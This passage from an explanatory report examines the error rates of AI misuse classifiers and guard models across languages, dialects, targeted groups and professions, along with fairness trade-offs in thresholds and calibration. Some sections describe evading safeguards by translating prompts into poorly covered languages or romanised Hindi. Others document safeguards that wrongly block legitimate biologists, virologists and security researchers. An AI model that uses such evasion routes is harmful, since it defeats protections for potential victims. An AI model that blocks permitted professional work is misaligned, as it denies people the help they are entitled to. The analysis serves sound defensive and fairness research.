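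The figures are also a poor guide to misuse classifiers because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, as well as for harmful use. The 2025 reports mention only its usage policy, while the 2026 reports list all of these grounds, so the periods may not be comparable. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become better at correcting them, or banned a different mix of accounts.

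### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires online services above a certain size to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the reporting templates. For content they remove automatically, services must report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of system, such as each classifier, and explain how they calculated the figures.

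Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when misuse is rare. The classifier in the running example is 99.95% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Precision is more informative, and reviewers can estimate it by checking removals. Recall also depends on the misuse that a service did not remove, so the service can't calculate it from removals alone. The templates mention the false-positive rate only as an example of another measure a service might describe.

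Davy argues that the law mostly requires services to report the wrong things, and that the accuracy information published so far is essentially meaningless. He wants services to have people judge samples of content and to publish precision, recall and prevalence. The Commission's templates include precision and recall, but each service chooses its own method, so two services' figures may not be comparable.

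The rules on differences between users are weaker still. The templates ask services to describe "where possible" how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories. Only very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to break accuracy down by official EU language. Anthropic calculated that it had far fewer users than that in the six months to October 2025, so this duty did not apply to it.

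Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. The overview says that the classifiers are Claude models, either prompted or specially trained, and that several can run at once to detect different harms. It contains no error rates because Anthropic publishes its completed templates separately. Anthropic notes that the format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. For instance, the accuracy fields concern removed content, but a refusal or a fallback to a weaker model removes nothing.

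## How much do error rates differ between languages, dialects and professions?

In recent tests, one guard model missed harmful text in Hindi almost five times as often as in English, and another flagged two-thirds of harmless Hindi prompts. Differences between professions may be even larger, but few figures exist. Almost all the numbers below come from benchmarks, because providers publish few error rates by user group.

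A classifier can over-flag a group by raising more false alarms on its members' harmless text. It can also under-protect a group by missing more harm in its language or more abuse aimed at it, and some classifiers do both. False alarms in a language hurt the people who write in it, while missed misuse can hurt speakers of any language. A high miss rate in Hindi also helps attackers who don't know Hindi, because they can use a translation program.

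### HaloGuard in 17 languages

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, measured both errors for a small guard model from the company Astroware AI. The guard reads the main model's responses as they appear. The test contained 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, and about 284 of the responses in each language were harmful. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Language | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
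|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 20 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 18 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 15 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 15 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 6 |

The guard missed about 63 of the 284 harmful responses in Hindi and 13 in English, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It also flagged harmless responses nearly three times as often in Hindi as in English. A different threshold for Hindi could not fix both errors, because the guard is worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless responses in Hindi. As evidence of harm, a flag on a Hindi response is less than a third as strong as a flag on an English one.

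Astroware generated extra training examples from the guard's failures on this same benchmark, so the guard's error rates on new text are probably higher in every language.

An earlier Astroware guard, which reads prompts, made a different mix of errors on the same benchmark. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the smaller of the guard's two versions flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the "Indic" group and 62.7% in the "Southeast Asian" group, compared with 22.1% in English. It missed only 5.8% of harmful prompts in the Indic group, 8.7% in the Southeast Asian group and 0.3% in English. The published averages work out only if the first group is Hindi alone and the second is Thai alone. The larger version, with five times as many parameters, still flagged 60.7% of harmless Hindi prompts and 52.6% of harmless Thai ones.

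The report also says that the false-positive rates for several other language groups were four to five times the English rate, but its English rate of 4.3% comes from seven other benchmarks. On the benchmark that all the languages share, the guard flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 16.2% in other European languages. The large gap for these groups therefore comes from comparing different test sets, although the gaps for Hindi and Thai remain when the test set is the same.

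### Hate speech in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models on short texts written or checked by native speakers. The harmful texts were hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones looked similar to hate speech, for instance because they quoted a hateful remark in order to object to it. These are the results for the guard models in five of the eleven languages:

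| Language | Harmless flagged: Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Hate missed: Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 60.7% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 48.9% | 30.5% | 63.5% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 43.5% | 31.1% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 69.0% | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 22.7% | 19.9% | 56.7% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

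These guards were built to judge requests to a language model, not to moderate hate speech, and the harmless texts were deliberately difficult. The high false-positive rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the guards wrongly flag ordinary traffic, and the differences between languages are more informative.

Each guard flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed far more hate, so false positive rates alone would wrongly suggest that the guards treat Hindi speakers best. The word list is the extreme case. It flagged no Hindi text, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test used Latin letters, as many people do when they write Hindi online.

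The larger Qwen3Guard was much better than the smaller one in most languages, but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi. In the nine other languages, the average area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.65 for the small model to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers judged the texts with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the texts were clear enough to people. A provider that upgraded its classifier and checked only the average across languages would see a large improvement and could overlook the lack of progress in these two.

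Even if a classifier has the same true error rate in every language, its measured error rates will differ by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten languages, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% in all of them, chance alone produces an average gap of about nine percentage points between the best and worst languages. They therefore compared each observed gap with the gap expected by chance in their data. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap in the rate of missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Its gap in false positive rates was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected.

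The same comparison weakens one of their conclusions. They describe PolyGuard as failing Arabic in both directions, because it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi and flagged harmless texts most often in Arabic. The gap in missed hate is larger than chance would explain, but the gap in false flags is not, so the evidence that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic more than other languages is weak. All three researchers work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and they disclose an interest in the paper's argument that classifiers should look for behaviour rather than words.

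### Southeast Asian languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate thousands of English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Burmese and Chinese. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 58.8% of the unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 59.7% in English and 29.4% in the other languages. Both tools may have missed some translated prompts because the translation had lost the harmful meaning.

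A third guard, the small Llama Guard 3 1B, caught about 45% of unsafe prompts both in English and in the other languages, but it was close to useless. Its precision across the whole test was 36%, the same as the share of test prompts that were unsafe, so its flags were no more accurate than picking prompts at random. These figures imply that it flagged about 46% of harmless prompts. A small gap between languages is therefore a good sign only if the classifier also works reasonably well in each of them.

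Shan and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 41.0% of multilingual jailbreaks, but they compare this with plain English requests. The comparison changes both the language and the type of attack, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to language.

Their own guard, SEALGuard, caught 97% of unsafe prompts with a precision of 99%. They trained it on a small part of the same collection, in which every harmless prompt came from one dataset and every unsafe prompt from others, so SEALGuard may have partly learned to recognise the datasets. They give no false-positive rates by language for any of the guards, so the study shows that guards miss unsafe prompts in these languages, but not whether any guard also flags too many harmless ones.

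### Why classifiers do worse in some languages

One cause is training data in which language correlates with harm. The Astroware developers at first translated only harmful prompts into other languages, so nearly all the Chinese text in the classifier's training data was harmful. The classifier learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless prompt on the same topic. Both scripts then appeared in both harmful and harmless examples, so the classifier had to distinguish them by meaning.

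The repair was only partial, since HaloGuard 1.0 still flagged most harmless Hindi and Thai prompts. Its developers blame scarce harmful examples, and say that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest share of them in the training data. Their own figures contradict this:

| Language group | Harmful share of its training examples | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
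| European (with Turkish and Hebrew in training) | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |

The three groups with the smallest share of harmful examples had by far the lowest false-positive rates. The total amount of data per language doesn't explain the difference either, because Indic languages average about as many examples each as European ones.

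HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on a different multilingual dataset but was again weakest in Hindi and Thai. The two guards were tested on the same benchmark and built on the same base model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, so either may be the cause. The base model may have been trained on less Hindi and Thai text, or the benchmark's translations into those languages may be poor. Qwen3Guard and the version of PolyGuard that Sabadin and colleagues tested are also built on Qwen models. Guards built on other model families might be weakest in other languages.

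Machine-translated training data causes further problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that translation models turned slang and terse requests into neat, formal sentences. A classifier trained on these learns a kind of Hindi or Thai that users rarely write. Some translation models refused to translate harmful prompts, and one refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless user message. One model's Yoruba translations often collapsed into repeated words. A language model used to check Amharic translations rejected 29 of 30, although a manual review found them accurate.

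In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a moderation classifier they built for the Singapore government. When they added local comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil to the training data, the classifier's scores fell, so they removed the translations. They suspect that the language model either softened the abuse or did not understand it.

Local idiom is a third cause. Singaporeans often write Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words and has its own slang and abbreviations. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on different data. Training on public English datasets gave an average F1 of 45.3%, while training on Singaporean comments gave 80.3%. Adding the English data to the Singaporean comments raised the average only to 81.5%.

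On a public test of Singaporean text, OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 score of 64.0% for Singlish and 7.4% for Tamil. F1 combines false flags and misses, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributes to the difference.

Romanised Hindi combines several of these problems. Many people use it in informal writing, but the Astroware developers instructed their translators to write Hindi only in Devanagari. They also acknowledge that messages mixing two languages are only partly covered. The guard's Hindi training data therefore contained little of the "Hinglish" that some users write.

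### The models' own answers

Apart from classifier errors, a provider's main model may also behave less safely in some languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in ten languages. People judged whether each answer was acceptable.

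On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Other languages generally scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10% to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. On privacy, other languages generally did better than English, which scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. These figures measure the models' answers, not the false-positive or false-negative rates of a misuse classifier. They matter for misuse detection because more harmful answers get through if the model and the classifier are both weak in the same language.

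A third language model also labelled the answers in the exercise, and its labels differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu and 10.6% for Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Developers often use language models to label their test data, so a judge that is less reliable in Japanese could make a classifier's Japanese error rate look higher or lower than it is.

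These figures depend on which prompts each test included, as well as on how well the judge works in each language. The judge and the human reviewers disagreed in no more than 5% of Cantonese cases, but the Cantonese test contained no jailbreak prompts. In the non-English tests that included jailbreak prompts, those prompts caused the most disagreement.

### Dialect and identity

Sabadin and colleagues summarise research that found unequal error rates within English before language models were commonly used for moderation. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can wrongly treat a word for a group of people as a sign of abuse. If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training data, the classifier may flag any sentence that contains it. Dixon and colleagues proposed testing for this with artificial sentences in which the researcher controls every word.

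In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" as other tweets. The two sets of tweets could differ in content as well as dialect, but an experiment in the same study kept the content fixed. Human annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Some of the original labels must therefore have reflected a misreading of the dialect, which a classifier trained on those labels would learn.

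Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on these annotators' labels would learn to flag harmless African American English and to miss abuse aimed at Black people.

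People also use hostile-sounding language with friends. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) found that a toxicity classifier scored many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it treated mock insults as real ones. In another 2021 test, four systems correctly cleared only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because it is common in ordinary text. Reclaimed slurs still cause errors. The small Qwen3Guard model that Sabadin and colleagues tested in 2026 flagged 52% of harmless sentences containing them.

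Most of this research is about social media. None of the recent guard-model tests above measures error rates for African American English, so the 2019 figure should not be read as an estimate for today's misuse classifiers.

### The same sentence about different groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, separated the effect of a group's name from the effect of everything else in a sentence. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, an English test of hate-speech detection, and filled each with seven groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and Black people. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Four language models from Chinese companies labelled every version. For each group they calculated

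excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

Because the wording is identical within a template, a difference must come from the group's name.

In the full benchmark, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song used only the shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), or three or four extra false flags on 96 templates.

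Much of the original gap came from the choice of test sentences. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The comparison was therefore confounded, because the kind of sentence varied along with the group named.

False flags on reclaimed slurs are still errors, and they would affect real users. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary messages and 40% of messages with reclaimed slurs, whoever writes them. If 5% of one group's messages contain such words, the classifier flags about 3% of that group's messages and 1% of everyone else's. A test that swaps only the group's name in a message would find no gap, because it measures only whether the name changes the verdict. A provider has to test messages that the group's members actually write to find out how many false flags they receive.

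Translating a benchmark into another language keeps the content the same, so it can isolate the effect of the language. But a translated benchmark can't measure how often speakers of that language are wrongly flagged for the questions they actually ask.

The gaps in missed hate persisted when the wording was the same. Hy4 Preview, which scored 96% balanced accuracy overall, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups. DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Both differences are well beyond chance. The gaps for the other two models were much smaller.

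The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech based on gender identity. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed only some versions, counting this one. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but here the verdicts changed along with the explanations.

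Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but not immigration status. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, though neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A provider that clarifies its rules can therefore create a gap for one group without closing the gap for another.

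This study groups sentences by the people they describe, not the people who wrote them. It therefore shows which victims a classifier protects less well, but not whether women or Black users receive more or fewer false flags.

### Professions

Biologists, security researchers and AI safety researchers are wrongly flagged more often because their ordinary work resembles misuse. A security engineer may ask how an exploit works to fix the flaw, and a nurse may ask what dose of a drug is dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls mistakes on such requests "boundary" false positives. Training on more ordinary examples can correct a classifier that flags "kill the lights" because of the word "kill". The nurse's question is harder to classify because it has the same subject and vocabulary as a harmful one, and the text may not reveal its purpose. Boundary errors also affect the same people repeatedly, which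 makes their accounts look suspicious.

Some classifiers barely distinguish between harmful and harmless answers to the same question. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but one was harmless and the other became harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, so its output depended mostly on the question. A guard like this would flag the nurse's conversation however careful the answer was. After further training, the false positive rate on harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions fell from 14.1% to 5.4% in a separate test.

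The developers had first tried an easier fix, which failed. They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar harmful ones. This halved the false-positive rate, but the share of harmful content the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points because it began classifying whole topics as safe. In a field such as virology, this kind of fix would help both scientists and people seeking weapons.

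Reflection AI's activation probe provides the closest thing to a measured gap between professions. It flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in one collection of coding work but about 19% of harmless sessions from an attack-testing company. If the probe catches 94% of harmful sessions in both settings, a flag multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by about 170 in the first and 5 in the second. The attack-testing sessions came from a vendor's tests, not from a sample of working security researchers, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

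The best-documented case for biologists is the launch of Claude Fable 5. In a small outside test, its safeguards blocked most questions on school biology and virology but none on computer security. The test compared question topics rather than users, but it suggests that one provider's safeguards can affect biologists and security professionals very differently.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an error. Anthropic doesn't count its deliberate blocks of professional virology and toxicology as false positives, even though they leave a virologist without an answer just as an error would. A rate calculated Anthropic's way would therefore leave out many of the harmless users whom the safeguards affect most.

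AI safety researchers have a similar problem, because they often need harmful text to build defences. To train HaloGuard 2.0 in English, its developers used about 198,000 unsafe responses, many of them from models with weakened safety training. When they prepared the earlier guard, the models they used for translation typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and more in languages with little training data. These refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate classifier, and they weren't clearly mistakes, since someone with bad intentions could ask for the same translation. But they left the developers with fewer harmful examples in the languages where these were already hardest to find.

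There are no comparable public figures for how often misuse classifiers interrupt AI safety researchers, or people in most other professions. Outside testers can translate a benchmark into Hindi to test another language, but they can't adapt it in the same way to reproduce the requests a toxicologist would make in a week of work.

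## What can providers do about unequal error rates?

Providers can narrow many of the gaps between users. But if misuse is more common in one group than in another, no classifier that makes mistakes can have the same false-positive rate, detection rate and precision for both groups.

### Why everything cannot be equal

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in 2017. Write p for prevalence, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

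FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false-positive rate follows from the prevalence of misuse (p), the classifier's precision (PPV) and its false-negative rate (FNR). True flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of all conversations, and there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for each true one. Multiplying the two gives false flags as a share of all conversations. Dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of harmless conversations, which is the false-positive rate. So if two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ.

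Suppose the prevalence of misuse is 1 in 100,000 in one group, as in the running example, and 1 in 10,000 in another. The classifier catches 90% of misuse in the first group, flags 0.05% of harmless conversations and has a precision of 1.8%. In the second group, the provider can match any two of those figures but not all three:

| What the provider matches | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
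|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | 90% | 0.05% | 15% |
| Precision and detection rate | 90% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 9% | 0.05% | 1.8% |

If the provider equalizes error rates, harmless users in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is much weaker evidence of misuse in the first group, where misuse is rarer. Equalizing precision and detection rates means flagging harmless users in the second group ten times as often as those in the first. To equalize precision and false positive rates, the provider would have to deliberately miss 91% of misuse in the second group, where misuse is more common.

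Chouldechova wrote about scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that one such score, COMPAS, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company that sold it replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

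Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 about scores rather than flags. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, misuse gets the same average score x in both groups, and harmless conversations get the same average score y in both. In a calibrated group the average score equals the prevalence, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

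which rearranges to

1 − x = y × (1 − p) / p

The left side is the same for both groups. If prevalence differs between them, the right side can be the same only when y is 0, and then x is 1. So only a classifier that is always right meets all three conditions.

Neither theorem explains most of the gaps between languages in tests of guard models. HaloGuard 2.0 did much worse in Hindi than in English on translations of the same conversations, so the share of harmful conversations was the same in both languages. A better classifier could close that gap. In live traffic, providers may not know whether the prevalence of misuse differs between groups, because a group with few confirmed cases might have little misuse, or the classifier might be missing most of it.

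### One threshold or several

Return to the language in which the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.5% instead of 0.05%, with 1 million conversations a day and 10 cases of misuse. To compare remedies, assume that the scores of misuse and of harmless conversations follow bell curves of the same width in every language. Count each missed case as 1,000 needless fallbacks. These are the daily results for that language:

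| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same raw-score threshold for everyone | 90% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Threshold that equalises false-positive rates | 71% | 0.05% | 500 | about 3,400 |
| Calibrated probability, threshold set by cost | 77% | 0.09% | about 900 | about 3,200 |

A single threshold on the raw score applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't require the provider to know who they are. But the same score is weaker evidence in this language than elsewhere, so it doesn't treat users equally in practice. The best outcome would be to repair the classifier, for example with better-balanced training data, and keep the single threshold. Users would still get false flags until the repair worked, though, and HaloGuard's developers found that their first repair left most harmless Hindi prompts flagged.

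In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed adjusting the threshold for each group, which changes how the provider uses the classifier's scores but not the classifier itself. Their "equal opportunity" condition requires that people who deserve a good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. In lending, these people are the applicants who would repay. In misuse detection, they are harmless users and the good outcome is not being flagged, so the condition requires equal false-positive rates across groups.

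The provider can do this easily for languages by using each language's ordinary traffic to limit its false-positive rate to 0.05%. In the example, this would avoid flagging 4,500 harmless conversations a day and miss about two more cases of misuse.

Those extra misses are the main argument against the method. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a system less sensitive in order to spare speakers of a dialect also protects those speakers less. Scams and harassment in a language mostly reach people who speak it. Hardt and colleagues answered the general worry by arguing that equal error rates shift the burden of a poor classifier from the group to the decision-maker, who can then improve it. But a provider that misses a phishing campaign loses much less than the victims do, so it has less incentive to improve its classifier than a bank that loses its own money on bad loans to one group.

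Hardt and colleagues also described a stricter condition, equalised odds, which requires the same detection rate as well. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier catches 90% of misuse in other languages and 71% in this one. To equalise both rates at that level, the provider would have to lower detection to 71% everywhere. This would do harm, because the provider would miss about 17 more cases a day without helping speakers of this language.

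No threshold helps where the classifier can barely tell harmful text from harmless text, as with Qwen3Guard 8B in romanised Hindi. But Sabadin and colleagues suggest that if the languages with the most false flags also have the fewest misses, the scores are probably just too high in some languages and too low in others, which a separate threshold for each language can correct. They call this pattern of errors coupling, and warn that its absence doesn't show that a classifier understands the text.

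### One standard of evidence

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel objected to equalising error rates. They recommended estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold, set by how much harm each kind of error does. For a provider, this means calibrating scores separately in each language and applying the same threshold to the resulting probabilities. A fallback then requires the same probability of misuse for every user, which corresponds to a higher raw score in the badly served language.

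They argued that error rates are a poor measure of fairness because they depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose a provider restricts every conversation with at least a 2% chance of being misuse. Penetration testers may have many harmless conversations just above that threshold, while poets have almost none. The testers would then have a higher false-positive rate, even though the provider applies the same standard to both groups. To equalise the rates, the provider would have to allow a tester's conversation with a 3% chance of being misuse or restrict a poet's with a 0.5% chance.

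Calibration can still hide unfair treatment, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 flagged conversations between virologists and a model are misuse. A score that gives every conversation a 2% probability of misuse is perfectly calibrated, but all 1,000 users might lose access to advanced biology. A better classifier might find 18 of the 20 cases among just 100 conversations. It would assign those 100 an 18% probability and the other 900 about 0.2%, and most of the virologists could carry on working. A provider therefore has to check how well the score separates misuse from legitimate use within each group, as well as whether it is right on average.

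The method also needs confirmed cases from every group. At the example's rates, a language with a million conversations a day would yield about 270 detected cases a month, but one with 10,000 would yield about three, which is far too few for calibration. The provider would have to pool small languages or use a similar language's calibration, and the resulting calibration could easily be wrong.

### Many overlapping groups

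Users belong to several groups at once. A Hindi-speaking penetration tester falls under the threshold for Hindi and the threshold for security work, which may conflict. Calibrating for each group separately doesn't solve this either. Suppose a classifier assigns a 2% probability of misuse to 4,000 flagged conversations, divided equally among four groups:

| Actual share of misuse | Security work | Other work | Average |
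|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| English | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The score is calibrated on average for Hindi speakers, for English speakers, for security work and for other work, but for Hindi-speaking security workers it is twice the true risk. A provider that checked only those four averages would miss this error.

Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to deal with such cases. The provider lists a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires the score to be calibrated in all of them. An algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores in which the average prediction is too far from the true rate of misuse, shifts those predictions, and searches again. Correcting an average error of δ for a share μ of conversations lowers the mean squared error by μδ². Since the mean squared error can't go below zero,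 the process must end. Every conversation gets a single probability, so the provider doesn't have to reconcile conflicting thresholds.

The guarantee depends on what counts as "too far". With a tolerance of one percentage point, a classifier that gave every conversation a zero probability of misuse would pass in every group, because misuse makes up only 0.001% of traffic. A provider could apply the method only to flagged conversations, where misuse is much more common. Even then, it would need to review about 1,400 flags from a group for an 80% chance of noticing that the true share of misuse was 0.9% rather than the predicted 1.8%. A group with 100 flags a day would produce that many in two weeks, but a group with two a day would take almost two years.

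Multicalibration also covers only groups that the provider can identify from its data. The provider can define groups by language, script, topic, software client or account age, but not by a profession that users never mention. Multicalibration makes probabilities accurate rather than error rates equal, so the theorems of Chouldechova and Kleinberg still apply.

### Should a user's group count as evidence?

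Providers can use group membership in two ways when estimating whether a flagged user is misusing the model. They can account for how reliable the classifier is for that group, for example by giving a flag on a Hindi conversation less weight than one on an English conversation if the classifier is less reliable in Hindi. They can also account for how common misuse is among people like the user, but this is much harder to defend.

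If the classifier is as accurate for the group with ten times the usual prevalence as for any other, applying the cost rule to calibrated probabilities would lower this group's threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detection rate would rise from 90% to 96%, and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.26%. In every million conversations from this group, the provider would catch about six more cases of misuse and flag about 2,100 more harmless conversations.

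Using accurate information about a group can prevent harm. If one missed case does as much harm as 1,000 needless fallbacks, catching six cases outweighs 2,100 needless fallbacks. But harmless members of the group would face five times the usual risk of a needless fallback because of what other people did, and they could do nothing to reduce it. The information may also be false. Applying an English false-positive rate to a language the classifier read poorly made its speakers appear to misuse the model 500 times as often as they did.

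A provider can separate the two uses by measuring the likelihood ratio of each score in each language and then applying the same prior odds to everyone. Users are then not penalized for the classifier's weakness in their language or for other people's misuse. If the prevalence of misuse differs between languages, the resulting probabilities will be somewhat wrong. An account's own history can then supply the missing information, and it has the advantage of being about the individual user. For example, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary for Astra to accounts it has assessed as higher-risk.

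Providers use broad characteristics, such as location, to decide who gets special access. For example, OpenAI restricts access to its cybersecurity programme for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. Such rules may be reasonable where a government could force a company to hand over its access, but they exclude harmless people because of where they live.

Inferring a user's group introduces new errors. Software can usually identify the language of a long message, but short messages, mixed languages and romanised Hindi are harder. Detecting African American English would amount to guessing many users' race, and storing the result would create a sensitive record that most people never agreed to. But knowing the dialect can protect people, since annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. One compromise is to let the classifier use the dialect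 when it processes a conversation, without ever saving the guess to the user's account.

### When users can change language

Anyone with a translation program can change the language of a prompt in seconds, whereas most of the traits that define groups in fairness research are harder to change. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. Translation raised the rate at which the prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The experiment shows how little effort switching languages takes, although the model is long out of date and the experiment tested refusals rather than a classifier's thresholds.

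Suppose the provider in the example has raised the threshold for the badly served language to equalise false-positive rates, and the people behind the other 90 daily cases of misuse learn of this and switch to that language. The provider then detects 71% of the 100 daily cases, so it misses about 29 a day instead of 12.

Misuse prevalence in the language is now 1 in 10,000, so a provider that sets the threshold by weighing missed misuse against false positives would lower it until the classifier catches 91% of misuse again. But this raises the false-positive rate to about 0.58%, slightly worse than the 0.5% that the remedy was supposed to fix. The classifier would then wrongly flag more honest speakers of the language because of misuse by people who may not speak it.

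To make switching languages less useful for evading detection, the provider can run the classifier on an English translation of each conversation as well as the original. It can also check whether the language differs from the account's past conversations, although bilingual users may switch for ordinary reasons. A classifier that is equally accurate in both languages works better than either measure, because switching then gives no advantage.

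### Verified access

To judge requests from biologists and security workers, providers need to know who is asking and whether they have permission, but the conversation often lacks this information, and changing the classifier's threshold can't supply it. Providers can get it through trusted-access programmes, which check a user's identity and work before loosening the restrictions.

Verification can greatly reduce the probability that a flagged account is being misused. In the earlier example, an account with 18 flags in 200 conversations had a 56% chance of being misused, because it could belong to either a persistent misuser or an unlucky specialist. Suppose half of all specialists can get verified but only one in 50 misusers can. If this account is verified, the probability drops to about 5%.

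Other users also benefit. Specialists were 1% of harmless users in that example but received 80% of the false flags. If half of them moved to a programme with its own safeguards, the classifier would raise about 3,000 false flags a day on the remaining traffic instead of 5,000, and its precision would rise from 1.8% to 2.9%.

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. The GPT-6 Astra system card compares how often the models completed authorised security tasks with standard safeguards and with the first level of trusted access, Daybreak Blue:

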